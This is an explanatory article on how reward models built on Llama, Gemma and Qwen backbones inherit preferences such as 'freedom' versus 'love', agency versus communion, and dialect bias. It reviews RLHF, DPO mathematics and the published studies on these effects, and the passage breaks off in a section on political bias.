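# How a Reward Model Inherits Preferences from the Language Model It Is Built On

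## What a reward model takes from the network it is built on

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in place of human raters because an assistant produces far more trial answers during training than any team of people could read. The training procedure adjusts the assistant towards answers that score well, so the assistant can pick up quirks in the reward model's scoring.

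Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called the backbone, which can already write and in most cases already follows instructions and behaves like a polite assistant. The backbone's earlier training may affect the reward model's scores. The reward model could inherit a preference for certain values, for the backbone's own phrasing, for long and heavily formatted answers, or for agreement with the user. Later training on human choices might remove these preferences or leave them in place.

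Reward models are built on a narrow range of backbones. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirty entries ranked highest in December 2024 on RewardBench, the most popular benchmark for reward models. About half had a Llama 3 model from Meta as their backbone, so any preference in that family could have passed into those reward models.

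Researchers say a reward model has a preference or taste for a property when answers with that property tend to score higher, other things being equal.

### How developers make an assistant

In the first stage, pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The result is a pretrained checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's weights, which continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Llama 3.1 405B Base, asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, gave the right name and then went on to governors, senators, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had gone through the later stages, answered in two sentences.

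Those later stages are called post-training. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example prompts with good answers. In preference tuning, people or another model pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like it more likely. Lambert points out that instruction tuning pushes the model towards one particular response, token by token, while preference tuning acts on whole answers and also steers it away from worse ones. Much of an assistant's manner, including its warmth, tone and tidy lists, comes from preference tuning.

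The reward model enters at preference tuning. The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, an OpenAI system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model on 31,000 prompts to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

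*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to tune the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method, known as DPO, is now common, and its mathematics is important for understanding what a reward model takes from its backbone.

Post-training recipes have since grown longer. By Lambert's account, Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts. The instruction examples came mostly from other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, so Tülu 3 could have learned those models' habits too. The leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training, and some laboratories train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one. A model described as "post-trained" may therefore have a complicated training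 history.

### From predicting words to giving a score

A language model has a deep stack of layers that turn text into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and a last layer that turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ouyang and colleagues removed that last layer from their instruction-tuned model and trained the rest to output a single number. In the usual implementation, which Lambert shows in code, a new linear layer computes this number as a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state at the answer's final token.

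A reward model adds only a small scoring layer to its backbone. The hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so a scoring layer for it needs about four thousand weights. The other roughly eight billion weights come from the backbone.

Developers choose a starting checkpoint partly by custom. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes starting a project's first reward model from an instruction-tuned checkpoint as standard practice. Later reward models can start from a preference-tuned version of the assistant, and developers who download a backbone often take a finished chat model with all of its post-training.

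Training then needs preference data: pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal rewards, the probability that a human labeller will choose the first is 50%. The probability rises to 73% if the first answer's reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Ouyang and colleagues describe the difference in reward as the logarithm of the odds that a labeller will choose the first answer.

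The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice that the rater actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The average loss falls as chosen answers score higher relative to rejected ones. Developers usually train on the data only once because a second pass risks overfitting, though Malik and colleagues found that two passes sometimes helped.

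This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no probability. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point separately, by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

The labels are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some contractors' labels predicted the other contractors' choices about 70% of the time. Two networks can fit such data about equally well and still disagree on many answers. When the data does not settle which answer is better, the starting weights can determine which one the reward model prefers.

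An LLM judge dispenses with the scoring layer altogether. Someone takes a finished assistant, last layer included, and prompts it to compare two answers or to grade one. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt of this sort, from a benchmark called MT-Bench. It calls for a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie, with instructions to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. No weight in the network changes. The verdict comes out of the same token probabilities that produce the model's ordinary answers, so only the wording of the prompt stands between the backbone's habits and the judgement. (Some developers do fine-tune a model for judging, which puts it somewhere between the two designs.)

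Language models prompted to act as judges give coarser scores than reward models with a scoring layer. When Malik and colleagues had judges rate answers from 1 to 10, the judges tended to give several of the four candidates the same score. Both designs are in serious use. On Malik and colleagues' benchmark, the best reward model with a scoring layer, built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama, scored 84.1, and the best judge, built on a Qwen model nine times that size, scored 82.1.

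### The reward inside a preference-tuned model

A preference-tuned backbone has already been trained once on what people like, and in a precise sense it still contains the result of that training.

Preference tuning by reinforcement learning looks for the policy, meaning the assistant considered as a source of answers, that maximises

average reward − β × (divergence of the new policy from the old one)

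The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the old policy. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the old one, even when moving further would increase reward.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues took over from earlier work. Write old(y|x) for the probability that the old policy gives to answer y on prompt x, and new(y|x) for the new policy's probability. Then the best new policy is

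new(y|x) = old(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward, divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible answer, so the new probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because, for each prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between the candidate policy and the distribution above. The candidate policy doesn't affect the first term, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the candidate matches that distribution.

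Now take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β × log( new(y|x) / old(y|x) ) + β × log Z(x)

The reward of an answer is β times the log of the factor by which its probability has changed, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute that term in practice because it requires a sum over every possible answer. But preferences depend only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels.

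If β is 0.1 and tuning raises the probability of a one-word answer from 0.02 to 0.08, the ratio is 4, its natural logarithm is 1.386, and the implicit reward is 0.139, apart from the prompt term. A rival answer whose probability falls from 0.05 to 0.025 has a ratio of one half and an implicit reward of −0.069. The gap between the two rewards is 0.208, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 55% chance that a rater would prefer the first answer. That preference is slight, even though tuning has multiplied the odds of the first answer against the second by eight. At β = 1, the same change in probabilities would imply a gap of 2.08 and an 89% chance. So the size of the implicit reward means little unless one knows β, and when β is small, a small difference in reward can change behaviour a great deal.

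The connection is even closer for a model tuned with DPO. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the log-ratio expression for r in the Bradley-Terry loss, which makes training the assistant and fitting a reward model to the preference data the same process. The checkpoints from before and after training together form that reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, a reward of this form can represent any Bradley-Terry reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

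The derivation in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) requires a policy flexible enough to be treated as an arbitrary function, and an old policy that gives every answer some probability. Real networks are less flexible, and real training stops before it reaches the optimum, so the implicit reward of an actual assistant only approximates the reward used in its training.

The log ratio shows which reward would explain a difference between two models, but it doesn't show that such a reward ever existed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, note that under mild conditions the formula applies to any two models, including two from different companies that never shared a reward. They use it this way, with a weighting to keep very rare tokens from dominating. (Their formula for the tuned policy has exp(β × r)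 where DPO has exp(r/β), so a large β in their paper means a weak restraint.)

The argument has a further gap when applied to building a reward model. The implicit reward is computed from the token probabilities of two checkpoints, but the builder has only the later checkpoint and discards the layer that produces its token probabilities. The new scoring layer therefore doesn't receive the implicit reward as a finished score, and any preference the reward model inherits must come through the hidden state.

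### How a new scoring layer could pick up an old taste

Christian and colleagues do not establish exactly how values pass from a backbone to a reward model. An invented toy case illustrates one way it could happen.

Suppose answers differ only in quality and polish. In half of the training pairs, one answer is better by one unit of quality and the two are equally polished. In the other half, one answer is more polished by one unit and the two are equal in quality. In both halves, raters choose the answer with the extra unit 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that rate corresponds to a one-point difference in reward, so the right reward gives one point for each unit of quality or polish.

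The backbone, however, represents polish three times as strongly. Its hidden state has two entries, one equal to quality and the other equal to three times polish. The new scoring layer has a weight for each, a and b, both starting at zero:

reward = a × quality + b × (3 × polish)

With zero weights, every answer scores zero, so the reward model gives both answers in a pair the same probability of being preferred. The first gradient step moves each weight in proportion to the average lead of chosen over rejected answers in the entry it multiplies. That lead is three times as large in the polish entry as in the quality entry, so b becomes three times as large as a. Because b also multiplies an entry that is three times as large, polish counts nine times as much as quality in the reward.

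After one step of size 1, a unit of quality adds 0.12 points to the reward and a unit of polish adds 1.04. Polish has already reached its proper value, while quality is still close to zero. An answer that is five units better but one unit less polished would therefore score lower. Nothing in the preference data favoured polish, so the imbalance came entirely from the backbone.

First, this leaves out long training. As training continues in the toy, polish stays near one point per unit while quality catches up, reaching 0.69 after ten steps and passing 0.9 after twenty-one. The inherited preference for polish over quality stays strong here only if training stops early. It would be permanent if the two properties always appeared together in the data. If every chosen answer were one unit better and one unit more polished than its rival, each step would push the weights in the same direction,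 and the nine-to-one ratio would persist however long training ran. Real preference data presumably lies somewhere in between, since good answers are often polished.

The toy also freezes the backbone, but most reward model training does not. Christian and colleagues, for instance, used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights inside the backbone along with the scoring layer. This can weaken or strengthen the polish signal. The optimiser matters too. Christian and colleagues, like Ahrabian and colleagues, used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Its first step moves every weight by the same amount regardless of gradient size, which would reduce the factor in the toy from nine to three.

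So the figure of nine is not a forecast. The toy model's more robust result is that a scoring layer can pick up a strongly represented property sooner than a weakly represented one, even when both predict the labels equally well. This is consistent with what Christian and colleagues found when they trained reward models on two different backbones with identical preference data. The gap between the two models was widest early in training and then narrowed. But that pattern would also fit any other account in which training gradually overrides something inherited, so it cannot establish the mechanism.

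### Three sources and how to tell them apart

A reward model may score long answers too highly because its backbone learned to favour them, either in pretraining, from the text it learned to predict, or in post-training, from wordy example answers or an earlier reward that favoured length. Or the backbone may have had no such preference, and the raters who labelled the preference data liked long answers. The scores look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A developer can relabel preference data fairly cheaply and can sometimes choose another checkpoint, but can do very little about somebody else's pretraining.

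Preference data is the easiest source to isolate, because researchers can train the same backbone on different sets of comparisons and see whether the scores change. Malik and colleagues did this with five backbones of seven or eight billion parameters, training each on the Tülu preference pairs, on a smaller collection called Skywork, and on both together. All five were better at spotting off-topic answers when trained on Skywork than on Tülu, by 7 to 22 percentage points. For factual errors, Tülu data gave better results on all five, by 8.5 to 12.9 points. Each figure is the best of several runs, so small differences are not very reliable, but a gap that recurs on five backbones is unlikely to be luck. These results measure accuracy rather than tastes, but the same grid of backbones and datasets could be used to study any property of the scores.

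Comparing reward models in the grid that share training data but have different backbones shows what the backbone contributes. After training on Skywork data, the reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct got 71.6% of the mathematics items right, and the other four got between 57.9% and 66.7%. But Qwen and Llama chat models differ in both pretraining and post-training, so comparing them cannot show which of the two is responsible for the difference in their reward models.

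Isolating the effect of post-training requires successive checkpoints from a single model lineage, which all share the same pretraining. If reward models are trained from each checkpoint on the same preference data, any difference between their scores must come from the stages between the checkpoints. Few companies publish their intermediate checkpoints, but the Allen Institute released those of Tülu 3. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from these checkpoints and from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B they descend from, using one dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference. They tuned the learning rate separately for each backbone, which is fair to the backbones but means the training setups were not identical.

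To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers can take checkpoints from different model families before any post-training and train reward models from them on the same preference data. Malik and colleagues made such a comparison possible by training reward models on the pretrained versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B with a shared data mixture. A less direct method is to check whether the pretrained model's token probabilities show the same leaning as the reward model, as Christian and colleagues did with Llama and Gemma, Google's open family. A match shows that the leaning existed before post-training, but not how much of it reaches the reward model's scores.

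An LLM judge makes the task simpler in one way, because it has no preference data of its own unless someone fine-tuned it to judge. Without that data, its preferences can come only from the two stages of its backbone's training and the wording of the prompt.

The sources also overlap in practice. The Tülu preference pairs include answers written by the instruction-tuned Tülu model, and Malik and colleagues point out that the same pairs were used to train the DPO version of Tülu. If a reward model is built on that version and trained on those pairs, the data influences it twice, once through the backbone and once directly. GPT-4o labeled the pairs, so a leaning that a careful experiment traces to the preference data may have come from another language model.

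## Moral vocabulary in Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models

In 2024 Rui Yang and colleagues trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma 2 2B and the other on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gives its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "freedom". In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues found this contrast using exhaustive token search, which scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer to the question. The search takes about 256,000 scores for a Gemma-based model and 128,000 for a Llama-based one, and is certain to find the highest-scoring single-token answer.

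The Llama-based model scored "freedom" only slightly higher than "LOVE", at 3.36 against 3.25. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 0.11 means a 53% chance that a rater would prefer "freedom". The Gemma-based model had a larger gap in the other direction. It scored "LOVE" at 4.56, while "freedom" was not among its twenty highest-scoring tokens and so scored no more than 3.86. The chance that a rater would prefer "LOVE" is therefore at least 67%.

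Christian and colleagues (2025) ran the search on ten high-ranking open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3 models. For each of the 45 pairs, they measured how similarly the two models ordered the tokens, then tested what predicted that similarity. In a follow-up paper, Christian and colleagues (2026) reported that sharing a backbone explained about 27% of the variance in similarity.

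That figure comes from an analysis that used the backbone as the only explanatory variable. When the 2025 analysis also included developer, number of parameters and leaderboard position, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the backbone's share was not significant at the usual 5% level. A stepwise version kept both, with a weight of 0.69 for leaderboard position and 0.05 for the backbone. But the two are hard to separate in such a small sample. The three large Gemma models ranked second, third and fifth, all six Llama models ranked between tenth and twentieth, and the one small Gemma model ranked thirty-first. The 27% therefore includes any contribution from size, developer and general quality, as well as from the backbone.

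Reward models on different backbones also agree about a great deal, so each backbone modifies a ranking that the models largely share. Christian and colleagues (2025) had the ten models score more than 7,000 items from EloEverything, a website where over 12,000 people have voted on which of two things they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two reward models was 0.55, which means that they put about 78% of item pairs in the same order. The models agreed less with the human voters, with an average correlation of 0.29, or about 65% of pairs in the same order.

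Some of the strangest scores probably come from the preference data. Words for minority groups score near the very bottom in both of Yang and colleagues' models. Christian and colleagues (2025) suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected answers, because comparisons collected for harmlessness include many hostile answers about these groups. A reward model can then learn to give the words themselves low scores.

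### Agency and communion

Two lists of favourite words are only anecdotal evidence of a difference, so Christian and colleagues (2026) set out to measure it using the "Big Two" from social psychology, agency and communion. Agency is the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success", "ability" and "freedom", and communion is relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists had already compiled and validated a dictionary of words for each.

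The same ten reward models scored the nouns from this dictionary as answers to 54 questions. Half asked for the greatest, best or "most good" thing, and half asked for the worst, "most bad" or most terrible thing. The wording also varied in small ways, such as using "ever" or "of all time".

The negative questions are a control. A reward model could score "love" highly because the word is common or suits a short answer, but then "love" would also score highly as an answer to a question about the worst thing ever. If the score reflects something like a value, it should drop when the question turns negative.

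On positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on negative questions. The effect sizes, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them), were between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.4 would mean that a randomly chosen result from the higher-ranking group beats one from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

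These preferences are relative. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The typical Llama-based model therefore also favours communion, and it ranks communion words higher within the top ten (an average position of 3.75, against 6.67 for agency words). The presence of agency words such as "freedom" and "opportunity" sets it apart from the Gemma-based models. Christian and colleagues argue that the top of the list matters most in practice, since an assistant trained on the scores will move towards the answers found there.

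A second dictionary, which sorts words by five moral foundations (authority, fairness, care, loyalty and sanctity), gave less consistent results. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. If these differences reflected values, they should reverse on negative questions, but only the care difference did. Authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction. Gemma-based models, for example, ranked loyalty words higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing, which looks like a preference for a kind of word regardless of the question. The fairness difference on negative questions was too weak to count. Of the seven categories in the two dictionaries, only agency, communion and care reversed as values should.

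The sample also allows other explanations. The ten reward models came from only five developers, and two of the four Gemma-based models are successive versions of the same Skywork model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while every Llama-based model has eight billion or three billion, so an apparent difference between Gemma and Llama could be an effect of model size.

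### The same difference in the language models' probabilities

If reward models get this leaning from their backbones, the backbones should show it when they answer the question themselves. Christian and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. In both the pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints, Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma the communion nouns, and the pattern reversed for negative questions.

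The paper reports the strength of this pattern as an F statistic, which compares the variation an effect explains with the variation left over and is around 1 when there is no effect. F was 58.3 for the instruction-tuned pair and 43.2 for the pretrained pair. These values mean that the effect explains 22% and 17%, respectively, of the variation left unexplained by the other terms in the analysis.

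Both tests have 208 degrees of freedom, which matches 54 questions times two models times two word categories, minus eight group averages. Each observation therefore appears to be one question put to one model. The questions are close paraphrases, so large F values show that the difference between these two models persists when the question is reworded, but not whether other Llama and Gemma models differ in the same way.

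To cover more models, Christian and colleagues used the implicit reward, with Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, the log ratio, log q − log p, determines the token's rank, because β and the prompt term don't affect the ranking.

The log ratio has a practical defect. A language model gives some probability to every token, including scraps of code that it would never produce as an answer, and two tiny probabilities can have an enormous ratio. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

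weighted score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

They call this the mixture-weighted log-ratio. Invented numbers show what it does:

| | Gemma's probability p | Llama's probability q | Log ratio | Average probability | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common token | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Junk token | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.000000005 | 0.00000005 |

The plain log ratio between the models is more than six times as large for the junk token as for the common token. Weighting reverses the order, making the common token's score several million times larger than the junk token's. The weighted score ranks tokens by how much they contribute to a difference that a user could notice, but it is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other.

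Christian and colleagues tested the formula on a model with a known difference. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B until it answered their positive questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared how well eight candidate formulas recovered those words. The mixture-weighted version ranked all ten words at the top, and it was one of the two best when the question format no longer matched the training examples. The test shows that the formula can detect a drastic change, but it was an easy test because the fine-tuned model gave few other answers.

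For the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, both instruction-tuned, the formula scored "Freedom" highest (0.504) and "Love" second lowest (−0.386). The lowest score went to the pair of asterisks that starts bold text (−0.506), so one of the largest differences between the two models is Gemma's tendency to answer in bold. The list also contains word fragments such as "Un", the third-highest token on the Llama side, which could begin "unity" or "unconditional love". The sixth-highest is "Friend", a strongly communal word.

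Christian and colleagues then compared each of seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with each of three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings. "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring tokens every time, and "Freedom" was among the highest-scoring in 17. These results are much better evidence of a family difference than the F statistics, although they rest on one question and two words.

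The gap between the two words also grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have stronger values. Against Llama 3.2 3B, the score of "Freedom" rises from 0.50 with the smallest Gemma to 1.29 with the largest. Llama's probability for the word is the same in both comparisons, so the whole rise must come from the largest Gemma assigning it a lower probability than the smallest does. Once that probability is negligible, a further fall raises the score without changing Gemma's output.

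In the comparison with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, "Love" is the only token on the Gemma side with a sizeable score, which suggests that this model gives it nearly all of its probability. If so, the published score of −0.644 implies that Llama 3.2 3B also gives "Love" a high probability, about 40%.

### Training on identical preference data

Public reward models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the backbone, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings for both. The preference data was either the Skywork collection, with about 77,000 pairs, or a subset of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a larger collection called Unified Feedback. Each run lasted two epochs. They saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps, or 16,000 comparisons, and later ran the full token search on each copy.

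With Skywork data, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first four saved copies. It levelled off about a third of the way through training, with the Llama-based model still higher on agency and the Gemma-based model higher on communion. Training was still on its first pass through the data at that point, so the gap stopped narrowing while the models were still being trained on new comparisons.

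The words whose scores changed most during training are the paper's best evidence for inheritance. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "compromises", "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". Training on the same comparisons moved the two models towards each other, as should happen if each started with its own leaning and the shared data pulled both towards one ranking.

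Individual top-ranked tokens are much less reliable than the median rank over a whole dictionary, so the median is the better measure for anyone repeating the experiment. At the end of the Skywork run, the Llama-based model's five highest-ranked tokens were "groot", "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE" and "imagination", and did not include "freedom".

More preference data shrank the final gap between Llama and Gemma, and the source of the data mattered little. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Skywork, a popular dataset for training reward models, has fewer.

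The estimate is rough because it rests on a handful of finished models, and it fits poorly with the levelling-off inside the Skywork run. If new comparisons stopped narrowing the gap after about 50,000, it isn't clear why a run on 106,000 would end with a smaller gap than a run on 53,000. One possible reason is that developers commonly lower the learning rate over the course of a run, so a model in a short run would stop changing much after fewer comparisons than a model in a long one. The two collections of comparisons might also differ in how relevant they are to these words.

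In an exploratory extension, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on a third backbone, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. These models favoured communion over agency even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. The Qwen gap did not narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened, and a gap remained after the largest run, on 106,000 pairs.

A leaning should shrink if preference data gradually overrides it, so the Qwen result needs another explanation. The data might contain little information about the words on which Qwen differs. Or the backbones might generalise differently from the same comparisons, so that training creates part of the gap. The difference would still come from the backbone in that case, but the reward model would have inherited a way of learning rather than an existing preference. The published experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

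The largest gap after heavy training appears in Yang and colleagues' models, which include the "love" and "freedom" pair. Yang and colleagues trained them on about 632,000 comparisons from a mixture of public datasets and then on Skywork, and the difference in agency and communion was still striking. Unlike the usual method, theirs keeps the backbone's original last layer, which produces token probabilities, and penalises training that damages the model's ability to write. Christian and colleagues suggest that such a penalty may protect the backbone's leanings along with its language. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same backbones on the same 632,000 pairs without the penalty. Until someone does, these models are weak evidence that ordinary training on large datasets leaves a gap, and their unusual method may partly explain the most famous example of the effect.

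### From single words to whole answers

In practice, reward models score answers that run to paragraphs, and these are too numerous to search exhaustively. Christian and colleagues (2025) instead adapted an optimiser from a method for finding text that breaks a chatbot's safety training. It swaps tokens one at a time to raise or lower the reward. On Yang and colleagues' Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring two- and three-token answers to the "greatest thing" question were "LOVE" and "LIFE" with asterisks around them. The preference for love therefore extends beyond single tokens, but a search on one Gemma-based model can't show that the contrast with Llama persists in longer text.

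Scores for single words can also mislead. Elle, also an author of the 2026 paper on inherited values, applied the one-word method to English dialects in *The Dialect Tax* (2026). Elle took parallel texts in Standard American English and other varieties, chiefly African American Vernacular English, and picked out tokens that occurred in only one version, such as "wanna" and "lil" in dialect and "Calculate" and "regardless" in the standard. As answers to the "greatest thing" question, dialect tokens scored higher on average than standard ones in all ten reward models that Elle tested.

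In whole texts, the preference for dialect varied with the type of problem, whereas the token scores alone would have led a researcher to predict a uniform preference. Elle took 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both Standard American and African American English, and scored the same correct answer after each version. The answer scored higher after the Standard American version for programming problems and after the African American version for logic and planning problems, with no clear difference for mathematics. The effects were small.

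Each half of this comparison has a flaw, though. The two sets of tokens differ in more than dialect, since "Calculate" comes from a mathematics exercise and is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The whole-text test scores the same answer to different questions, but a reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point for each question, so a difference in score between two questions may mean nothing. Neither half shows how these reward models would score an answer written in dialect, which is the case that matters for training an assistant.

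A study of tact shows a similar problem for values. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave language models short scenes in which someone asks for an opinion on a cake they baked or a poem they wrote. Each scene gives the speaker's true opinion as one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight things to say. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to describe a one-star cake as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it puts on informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and appearing to be a certain sort of speaker.

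One study preference-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of seven or eight billion parameters on two datasets with two algorithms, for eight combinations in all. The weights the models placed on informing and on the listener's feelings changed most in the first quarter of training. As one would expect, a dataset aimed at truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight on informing, and one that stresses harmlessness raised the weight on the listener's feelings. But the difference between the two backbones persisted under every combination of dataset and algorithm, much as differences between backbones did in the reward models of Christian and colleagues.

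Qwen put more weight on informing than Llama did, and generally less on the listener's feelings, yet Qwen-based reward models were the most communal of the three families in the one-word tests. Someone who read "communion" as warmth would have guessed wrong about which model is more tactful. The two results may not conflict, because the models differ in size and version, and valuing relationships isn't the same as sparing someone's feelings. The dictionary results show that reward models on different backbones rank certain words differently, but they don't yet show how those reward models would judge a kind answer against a candid one.

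Murthy and colleagues' results also hint at how a reward model's leanings could spread to the models trained with it. Their reinforcement learning runs all used ArmoRM, one of the Llama-based reward models in the ten-model survey, and both backbones, Qwen and Llama, ended up projecting about the same balance of honesty and kindness. With DPO, which uses no separate reward model, Qwen moved almost entirely to the honest end and Llama stayed closer to the middle. The shared reward model may have drawn the two together in the reinforcement learning runs, though the algorithms also differ in other ways.

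Opinion surveys can test reward models on full answers instead of single words. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the possible answers to 493 Pew Research Center survey questions, turned the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The match with people in general depended mostly on which reward model was used. On a second dataset, of conversations between people and chatbots, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that range may only reflect differences in the scale of the scores, because multiplying every reward by ten keeps the ranking the same but makes the percentages far more extreme.

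The order of the groups was more stable. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67, and the closest groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. Because the ordering recurs across seven reward models, it can't be peculiar to one backbone. It could come from text that all the backbones were trained on, from similar preference data, or from the measure itself, since a group whose members disagree a lot will be close to any reward model that scores the options fairly evenly. The seven models differ in both backbone and data, so the study can't separate these explanations. It does show that comparing Llama with Gemma won't reveal any leaning they share.

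### Did the difference come from pretraining?

Christian and colleagues conclude that the value differences originate in pretraining. Their training runs alone can't establish this, because every reward model they trained started from a checkpoint that Google or Meta had already instruction-tuned and preference-tuned. Either company's tuning could have taught its model to answer "love" or "freedom".

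The evidence for pretraining as the source therefore comes from the log-probabilities. The pretrained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B differ on agency and communion in the same direction as their instruction-tuned versions, so post-training didn't create the difference from nothing. It may have strengthened the difference, weakened it, or replaced it with a similar one learned from example answers. The F statistic is larger after instruction tuning, but that doesn't show which of these happened, because F also rises when answers become more consistent across questions.

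The Skywork runs have not been repeated from the pretrained checkpoints of the same two models. A gap of similar size would mean that post-training isn't needed to produce it. At two or three billion parameters, the experiment would take little compute.

The dialect study comes close to such a comparison, for a different preference. Elle tested two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, one built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and the other on its instruction-tuned version. With whole problems, the average difference between the Standard American English and African American English versions was +0.41 for the first model and −0.19 for the second. A positive number favours Standard American English, so the preference reversed. Elle takes this to mean that the bias is not a fixed product of the pretrained backbone.

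Since that test compares scores for different questions, the change of sign may only reflect differences in each model's baseline score for each question. The token scores are safer to compare because every token answers the same question. Both reward models favoured the dialect tokens, by 0.34 standard deviations with the pretrained backbone and 0.18 with the instruction-tuned one. The preference was therefore present without any post-training of the backbone, and about half as strong with it. This supports the view that pretraining sets the direction of a preference and later training changes its strength. However, this is a single pair of models, which may differ in their training settings as well as their backbones.

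*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) studies political leanings in reward models built on Pythia, a family of language models with pretraining but no post-training. Each preference pair contrasted a true statement or correct answer with a false one, drawn from science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions, or simple facts written by other language models. The researchers searched the data for political content, found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it.

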